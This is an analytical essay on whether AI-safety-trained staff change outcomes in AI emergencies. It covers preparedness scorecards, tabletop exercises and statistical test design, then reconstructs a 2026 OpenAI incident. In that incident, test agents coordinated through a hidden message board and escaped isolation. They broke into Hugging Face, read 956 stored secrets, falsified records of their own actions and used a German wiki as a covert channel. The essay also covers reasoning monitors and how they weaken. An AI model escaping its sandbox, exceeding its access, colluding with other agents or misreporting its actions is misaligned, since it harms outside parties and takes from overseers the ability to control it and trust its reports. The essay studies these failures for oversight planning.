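The main defence of the index is that these studies were done too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and Britain for longer. At first the correlation between index scores and deaths per head was 0.52, even worse than in the worldwide study. By the end of 2020 there was none, and by July 2021 it was -0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per head. The correlation with the share of known cases that ended in death was stronger still, at -0.74. Differences in counting may also explain part of the early result, because a country with good laboratories records deaths that another country misses.

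Goldschmidt's figures are a fair reason not to call the index worthless, but they come from a small group of countries, and by July 2021 vaccines were widely available in Europe. A score that partly reflects how rich and well run a country is would predict a successful vaccination campaign even if it didn't measure readiness for an outbreak.

The defence is also little help to people preparing for AI, because a score that begins to predict results after a year and a half is too late for a critical moment. Epidemiologists could check their index against dozens of countries that faced the same disease. AI testing bodies are few and have faced few serious incidents, so it may be many years before anyone can check an AI scorecard in the same way. Until then, planners should repair any faults a scorecard finds and take a good score to mean only that it found none.

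### What detection and response would need

A scorecard covers people and posts, but a government also needs a process for handling warnings. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides that process into three stages. In detection, officials receive information about a threat. In escalation, they recognise it as a threat and pass it to someone senior. In response, the government acts in time to make a difference.

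They looked for gaps by working through three invented emergencies: an AI system that speeds up AI research until nobody controls it, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons. In the first, a company's AI assistant has made its research two to three times faster before the emergency begins. That looked remote in 2024, but METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was very roughly a twofold speedup.

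Their account of escalation is the most useful part for staffing. In the first scenario, some employees are worried about national security but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Even if one of them reaches a junior official who tells a senior one, the senior official may not see why a system that is good at AI research is a security problem, and may dismiss the report. The person receiving the report at each step needs to understand the warning, because one untrained person in the chain can be enough to lose it.

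Wasil and colleagues recommended monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in American nuclear plants. They also wanted a dedicated emergency office, regular drills, and written plans with triggers, flowcharts and the phone numbers of people at AI companies and computing providers. They warned that forecasting what AI will be able to do and working out how it could cause harm are separate skills from machine learning, so an agency could hire many good engineers and still lack those skills.

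Two years later, governments have acted on parts of this. California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, but the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system passes a dangerous level of ability. METR has staff inside Anthropic who are similar to resident inspectors, but the company can ask them to leave.

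Wasil and colleagues proposed that within 48 hours the government should halt development of a dangerous system, secure the model and convene experts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models faster than that, but apparently without convening experts.

### What the exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding crisis and participants discuss what they would do, without touching a real system. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI incidents in June 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through a simulated attack involving an AI system, mainly practising sharing information.

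RAND, a large American research organisation, has made a series of these games. They last two hours, need no preparation and usually involve 10 to 16 players. Girven reported for RAND that it had run 52 games by October 2025, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account. The players take the parts of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first learn that a cyberattack through cars, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

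In all four runs, players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare to prevent a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Some steps made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. Players also doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines, or that it knew which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and many noted that most such people work for companies.

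This is some support for the idea that trained people are scarce at critical moments. But the players were saying what they would like to have, and officials who are asked what they lack in a crisis usually name something. They also don't always ask for AI specialists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Those players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which is a job for public health.

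The best-documented exercises with British involvement took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where AISI worked with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian research institute, on sessions for 15 to 20 senior officials each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals are using FlowGPT, an invented model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Then a rival releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

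The officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer. Shamir and colleagues list a government's own technical capacity among the participants' priorities. But such capacity was little help to CAISI in June. An exercise that brings everyone together is also unlikely to reveal that some of them would have been left out in a real crisis.

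Another RAND game may help explain why that happens. In its scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company says it has already done so. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in six runs, players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected a big advantage for whoever succeeded first wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Safety advisers may depend on those procedures to be heard.

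Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI developers, racing to build more powerful systems. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years repeatedly saw the race increase instability, companies' interests diverge from their governments', and the outcome depend heavily on international cooperation. These are the facilitators' impressions, and the game's rules may have produced some of the patterns. The game is better suited to teaching strategy than to testing whether a duty officer can be reached by phone.

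AI companies hold exercises too. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware), drawing on Axios, reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been preparing privately for a rogue AI that damages banks, communications or power and water supplies. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through such scenarios. No company seems to have published what went wrong in an exercise, so outsiders can't tell whether any safety team got a chance to object.

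Most of this work produces ideas, as intended, but it is less useful for measuring readiness. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes security researcher Brian Donohue, who complains that people who hold an exercise without a clear purpose end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". One remedy is to choose the measures of success beforehand, such as response time and whether the alarm reached the right person.

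### A direct test of the staffing claim

An exercise could test whether people with safety training change decisions. Organisers would choose two roles, perhaps the head of the testing agency and the national security adviser's AI specialist, and run one scenario many times. People with safety training would fill both roles in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and equally senior and able people from other fields would fill them in the rest, with the same briefing papers. Without comparable groups, the test might show only the benefit of having able people in those roles.

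Judges would then score a transcript of each run, with names and biographies removed, against a list of points agreed in advance. They should also guess which kind of run each transcript came from. If they guess right much more often than chance, they are recognizing the trained players by their language, and the scores may be biased.

The Robot Insurgency scenario would suit this well, because it has a hidden truth to score decisions against. A group that mobilises against China in the first turn makes the second turn much harder than a group that protects its networks and holds off on blame. But safety people spend their careers thinking about rogue AI and may blame one out of habit, and in this scenario they would be right. In some runs, the second turn should therefore reveal that a state was responsible, with the first turn unchanged, so that participants have to rely on judgement rather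 than habit.

Nobody appears to have run this comparison. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) has the nearest design. It gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to two committees at once, one of people and one using OpenAI's GPT-4. But that changed everyone on the committee, and it compared people with a machine. RAND's four Robot Insurgency groups differed in experience. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. But RAND didn't assign them at random or score them, and it made small changes to the scenario between runs.

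Testing whether trained people make a difference would take far more than four runs. Players in the same room influence each other, so each run counts as one result however many people take part, and the 119 participants in the virus exercises amount to ten results. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each half of the test needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² runs, where *d* is the effect of the trained people divided by the ordinary spread (the standard deviation) of scores between runs. The test therefore needs 50 runs in all if *d* is 0.8, a large effect, and 128 if *d* is 0.5. A yes-or-no result needs more runs. Detecting a rise in good decisions from 30% to 50% of runs would take about 180 in all.

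Fifty runs are feasible. With 12 players for two hours each, they would take 1,200 hours of players' time, less than the 1,400 that RAND had used by October 2025. But RAND spreads its games over many scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* describes 26 RAND games on loss of control, or about five per scenario. Players who repeat a scenario would already know its twist, so the test would need 600 different people, 50 of them with safety training. Most would have to be mid-level staff, because too few cabinet secretaries would be available.

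Even a clear success in an exercise might not carry over to a real crisis. Players know that something is about to go wrong, whereas a real warning sign arrives among many other messages. They also all give the problem their attention for two hours. Nobody risks losing a job for objecting or has a billion dollars of revenue at stake, and no chief executive calls the treasury secretary. The trained person is in the discussion because the organisers included them.

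A failure would be more informative, because if trained people made no difference in a large, well-run test under such favourable conditions, they would be unlikely to make much difference in worse ones.

Organisers can also deliberately make the conditions harder. They could hide the first warning among routine reports, or let another player lobby the officials in private. They could also move the trained people to a separate room and let them communicate only by notes, which is closer to CAISI's position in June. If the advantage disappears when the trained people leave the room, a funder should spend on getting such people into the room where decisions are made before paying to train more.

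## Judging afterwards whether the people made a difference

Real incidents are better evidence than exercises, but nobody chooses at random who is on duty, and each incident happens only once. To find out whether a safety person changed the outcome, an investigator has to reconstruct a single case in detail. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. List the decisions people took, including decisions to carry on as before.
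2. Find out who knew what, and when.
3. Ask what the next most likely holder of the post would have done.
4. Look for evidence that would exist only if the person mattered.
5. Compare the case with similar events.

Decisions to carry on are easy to miss because they often leave no memo. For the second step, dated messages and access logs are better evidence than interviews, since people who know the outcome tend to remember having worried about it.

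The third step compares the person who held the job with a realistic substitute. If a company chose its head of testing from two finalists who would both have blocked a release, it made little difference which of them got the job, however well the winner did it. Investigators can sometimes check this by giving the runner-up or the deputy the information available on the day of the decision, without telling them the outcome, and asking what they would decide.

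The fourth step is the core of process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single events. The investigator works out what traces each possible explanation would have left, and looks for them. For example, an adviser can't have caused a launch delay without knowing about the launch beforehand. But knowing beforehand doesn't show that the adviser caused the delay, because plenty of other people also knew. A message in which the chief executive moves the date an hour after the adviser's objection, and gives the objection as the reason, is much better evidence because it is hard to explain in any other way.

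The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the person mattered:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of finding the evidence if the person mattered ÷ chance of finding it if they didn't)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that the adviser mattered. A written objection might turn up in 90% of cases where an adviser mattered and 60% of cases where they didn't, since advisers object to many things. Finding one raises the chance only to 39%. The chief executive's message might turn up in 40% of cases where the adviser mattered and 4% of cases where they didn't. Finding the message as well raises the chance to about 87%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Searching properly and not finding the message lowers the chance from 39% to 29%. These percentages are invented, and two investigators might choose different ones, but writing them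 down shows where they disagree.

Planners should also write down predictions before anything happens, because supporters of a safety team can explain almost any outcome in its favour afterwards. If a company ignores the team, they can say it needed more people. If the company cancels a release, they can say the team worked, and if nothing happens, they can credit the team's quiet influence. A dated prediction, lodged with someone outside the organisation, rules out some of these explanations. It should name the post and the decision, and state what the holder will do and what someone without safety training would do instead. For example, a planner might predict that if agents in a test reach the internet when they shouldn't, a trained duty officer will stop the test within an hour, while an ordinary security engineer would let it finish. If someone had lodged that prediction about OpenAI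 in the spring of 2026, they could have checked it against a real case within weeks.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. The agents left each other notes on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26, and most of the dates below come from it.

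| Date | What happened | Was a trained person present? | Informed? | Able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Possibly; OpenAI doesn't describe the team | Partly | Unknown |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the board | Responders were on call; their AI training is unknown | Yes | Apparently; they advised that the test need not stop |
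| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service; tests resumed on July 7 | Responders and their leaders; training again unknown | About the break-in, but the leaders didn't know about the board | Yes |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Not known at OpenAI; Hugging Face had its own security team | Apparently not at OpenAI; yes at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 |
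| July 16 to 17 | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Unknown | About the attack, but not its source | Only as a customer |
| July 19 to 21 | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests; it found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21 | Responders; training unknown | Fully from July 20 | Yes |

The column on training is the least satisfactory, because OpenAI mentions "on-call response staff" and "an internal team" but doesn't say whether any of them had worked on AI safety. A planner who had listed these posts beforehand would know whether the people in them had that experience.

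These events fell on weekends, though. June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 and July 19 were Sundays, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

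### The decisions to carry on

The best chance to prevent the attack was probably in May. According to OpenAI, the model that did most of the damage was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and training sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings. Acting then might have changed both what the model learned and what it could access. But the published account ends with the sighting, so it is unclear whether the team reported what it saw. If a manager dismissed its report, the team lacked influence, but if it told nobody, it may have lacked training or a person to tell. More safety staff would help with only some of these problems.

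On June 27 the responders had the central fact, because they had traced the activity to a particular test and knew about the message board. Someone trained in AI safety might have noticed that agents meant to be isolated were cooperating, and treated this as a warning sign. But they might also have let the test run, because models often cheat in tests and this one asked them to attack software, so suspicious network traffic was not surprising. Training would not necessarily have led to the decision that now looks right.

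Stopping the June test would not have been enough either. The attack came from tests that OpenAI started on July 7 or later, and the agents got out through a different weakness. The finding about the message board needed to reach the people handling the next problem, and apparently it didn't. Eight days later, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the board or see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other.

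The restart on July 7 is therefore the decision that most resembles one a planner would put on a list. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). If someone else had made the decision, it would presumably have been another manager with the same information, who would probably have approved the restart too. A safety researcher might have asked how agents in separate tests had learned the same trick. This is the best argument for the staffing claim in the incident, because one person with access to both the June and July findings, and the power to delay a restart, could plausibly have prevented the attack. But a rule requiring responders to read earlier alerts about the same test would also have given them the missing fact.

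An investigator would want to see any request to stop the June test, any objection to the restart, and the replies to them. OpenAI's technical report includes none of these and gives no reason for the June 27 advice. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because the report is mainly about technical lessons and the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. OpenAI's judgement of its own response also differs between documents. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, says they "should" have.

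### Whether a better alarm would have been enough

OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. The system uses AI to look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write down as they work.

If this is right, duty rotas and software mattered more than the number of safety staff. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8 and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face more than 76 hours later. Contacting one person who had clear authority to stop the tests would have been early enough at any time in the first two days. Covering such a post day and night takes about five people, and a company of OpenAI's size could find them without the safety field growing.

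However, there are good reasons to discount the claim. OpenAI improved the system to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the test partly covers behaviour the system was already adjusted to detect. OpenAI has not published how often the system raises false alarms. If responders get dozens every night, they will soon learn to ignore alarms. The company also has an interest in presenting the failure as something a tool can fix.

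In July OpenAI had similar monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. A safety person who had persuaded the company to extend the monitors to these tests in the spring might have done more good than anyone on duty in July. But supporters of the staffing claim would have to show who asked for the extension and how the company answered, because they can't assume that a safety person is behind every useful system.

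An alarm's usefulness also depends on what people do when they receive it. The June 27 alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, and they let the test continue. A better alarm might have reached them sooner and given them more information, but the record contains no evidence that they would have stopped the test.

The outside investigation gives another reason not to rely on monitoring alone. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small experiments. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so a system that reads it might have caught them. This kind of monitoring may become less effective. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, can reveal substantially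 less about misbehaviour. As monitoring becomes less reliable, companies will depend more on people who can judge a system from other evidence.

Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with automated checking. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. People caught these errors, but the investigators expect they missed others. This supports the case for trained people, at least in investigations, though the investigators could not have covered the material in the time they had without AI help.

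### What OpenAI changed

Several of the changes OpenAI announced are about authority. In the technical report, it promises to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who can pause or end an activity, and who can approve restarting it. The most severe alerts now page people at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

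Under the 30-minute rule, responders would now have to stop a test unless they could show that nothing was wrong, whereas in June they left one running because they saw no need to stop it. The rule should help most when the person on duty is inexperienced or unsure. If the page had taken 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target, and the decision another 30, the tests on July 19 would have stopped about an hour after the alert, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

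The rule still leaves two decisions that require expertise, and trained people would probably add most there. Someone has to decide whether an alert is false, and a tired responder with a queue of alerts may be too quick to decide that it is. Deciding whether to approve a restart is harder because there is no simple default. If a company never restarted a test, it couldn't study its models.

OpenAI also paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. The extra people came from inside the company, as they did at Anthropic.

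### What the outside investigators changed

OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues' inquiry to what the agents did between June 26 and July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The May sighting was outside those dates, and OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The inquiry was not meant to explain how staff handled the warnings, so the fact that the investigators didn't discuss any employee's role is no evidence about whether employees mattered.

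There is good evidence that the investigators influenced a smaller matter, the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI had them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them 1,196 transcripts, compared with about 285 before. The investigators say that the last visit was meant to address limitations they had noted in their second draft. This would be unlikely if nobody at OpenAI had paid attention to them. A conventional security firm might also have asked for more data, but would probably have asked fewer questions about how the agents reasoned.

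It is much less clear whether the investigators affected the remedies. OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They acknowledge that they made some drafting choices partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

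Nolan quotes critics who wanted much more. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, thought the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on companies for future access. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to what the investigators could not examine than to what they found. An inquiry into whether staff made a difference would need the company's internal messages and the right to question the people on duty.

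One finding by Wijk and colleagues is a reason not to judge people by results. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers think an outside process probably killed the agents, but they don't know what it was. An engineer who stopped them on purpose would deserve a good deal of credit, but if a routine computer process did it, OpenAI and Hugging Face were lucky. Anyone who looked only at the falling number of attacks could easily credit whoever was on duty in either case.

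### Similar events

AISI's own incident followed OpenAI's disclosure within days. Its agents' unauthorised activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Out-Law reports that AISI then quickly declared an incident and ended the tests.

The comparison gives evidence both for and against the staffing claim. AISI's staff specialise in testing dangerous AI, but its agents still acted against outsiders for several days before anyone noticed. The staff had allowed internet access, so traffic alone was not a sign of trouble. Once they noticed, they stopped the tests, which OpenAI's responders had not done in June, but they had the advantage of having read OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier.

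A better comparison may come from inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that the company had paused a different unreleased model after it escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The warning was much the same, but the company responded in the opposite way. It would be useful to know who asked for the pause, and whether anyone like that was involved in June. The difference in response might have nothing to do with people, since a public post is harder to overlook than traffic on an internal network.

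In the third case, OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Nolan, the activity stopped abruptly after visits from visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses. Independent researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

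If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had enough influence to stop the agents but not enough to tell the public. A single rating for each post would hide that difference. Investigators should rate the power to stop a system separately from the power to warn people outside the company.

The people who most clearly ended the July attack worked at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits both a system that uses AI to sort security signals and staff who worked around the clock. These staff were doing ordinary security work, and nothing suggests that the AI safety field had trained them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, which is another point in favour of rotas.

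### Why the answer stays uncertain

There are too few serious incidents to compare statistically. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases in which agents clearly went against their developers' or users' intentions, and that it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst ones. That would help, but a log of failures isn't enough to judge whether safety people made a difference, because it leaves out the failures they prevented. If someone had stopped the training in May, the only trace might have been a delayed experiment and some annoyed colleagues, and Hugging Face would never have known that it had avoided an attack.

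The log should therefore include alarms that were not followed by harm, and investigators should draw cases from it at random. Otherwise they will mostly study occasions when people failed, and may wrongly conclude that people rarely help. Near misses are also far more common than disasters, so a few companies could collect a useful number of them within a year or two.

Most of the people who describe an incident have an interest in who gets the credit. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. An internal alert did prompt OpenAI's investigation on July 19, but it concerned other activity. By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems and announced it, and OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about stolen passwords. OpenAI's statement is defensible, but a reader could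 easily think that OpenAI had caught the attack first. Safety groups and their funders may be tempted instead to credit the people they trained.

Secrecy makes these accounts hard to check. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. But Nolan found that the European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report. The rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Witnesses also leave. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact in the inquiry.

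Tracing a result back to the money that trained someone is harder still. Suppose a grant pays to train 100 people, and one of them later stops a dangerous test. If that person had a 60% chance of reaching the post without the grant, and the next most likely holder had a 50% chance of making the same decision, the grant deserves 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth, of the credit. The funder will rarely know either probability. Credit can also be counted more than once. If three programmes were each indispensable to the same career, each can truthfully say that the decision would not have happened without it, and their claims add up to 300%. This could easily happen, since people in Bergal's survey named up to four main influences on their careers.

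Funders can avoid some of this by agreeing how to divide credit before they know who succeeded. They should also report on all 100 trainees, because reporting only the one who succeeded makes almost any programme look good.

### What would count against the staffing claim

The following findings would weaken the claim, particularly if they came from cases chosen at random:

- Faced with similar alarms, trained and untrained people stop or escalate them equally often.
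- In serious incidents, trained people are repeatedly present, informed and free to act, and make the same choices as everyone else.
- Rules such as the 30-minute pause work equally well whoever is on duty.
- Most successful interventions come from people the safety field neither trained nor recruited.
- A company's decisions stay the same when trained holders leave and other people replace them.
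- The field grows for several years without filling a larger share of the listed posts.

Only large differences would show up quickly. Detecting an increase in good decisions from 30% to 50% would take about 180 alarms, the same number as for exercises, and more if the alarms varied a lot. The last finding would be the easiest to check, since it needs only a list of posts and a yearly count. Trained people might still be valuable in posts, but the finding would remove the main reason to expect a larger field to put them there.

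The July incident already provides one case for the fourth finding, because Hugging Face's security staff cut off the attack. It might also provide one for the second, if the people on call on June 27 had safety training. The incident is stronger evidence that someone with authority must see every warning than that OpenAI needed many more safety staff.

A disaster at a company with no trained safety people in post would not count against the staffing claim, since that is what the claim predicts. Neither would a disaster where the trained person never heard about the danger. But supporters can then excuse any failure by saying that the person lacked the right training, information or authority, and so was never really in place. The only protection against this is to record, before any incident, who holds each post, what training they have and how much influence they have. Anyone who would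 have credited the staffing claim if the responders had stopped the test on June 27 should be equally willing to count their decision not to stop it as evidence against the claim.
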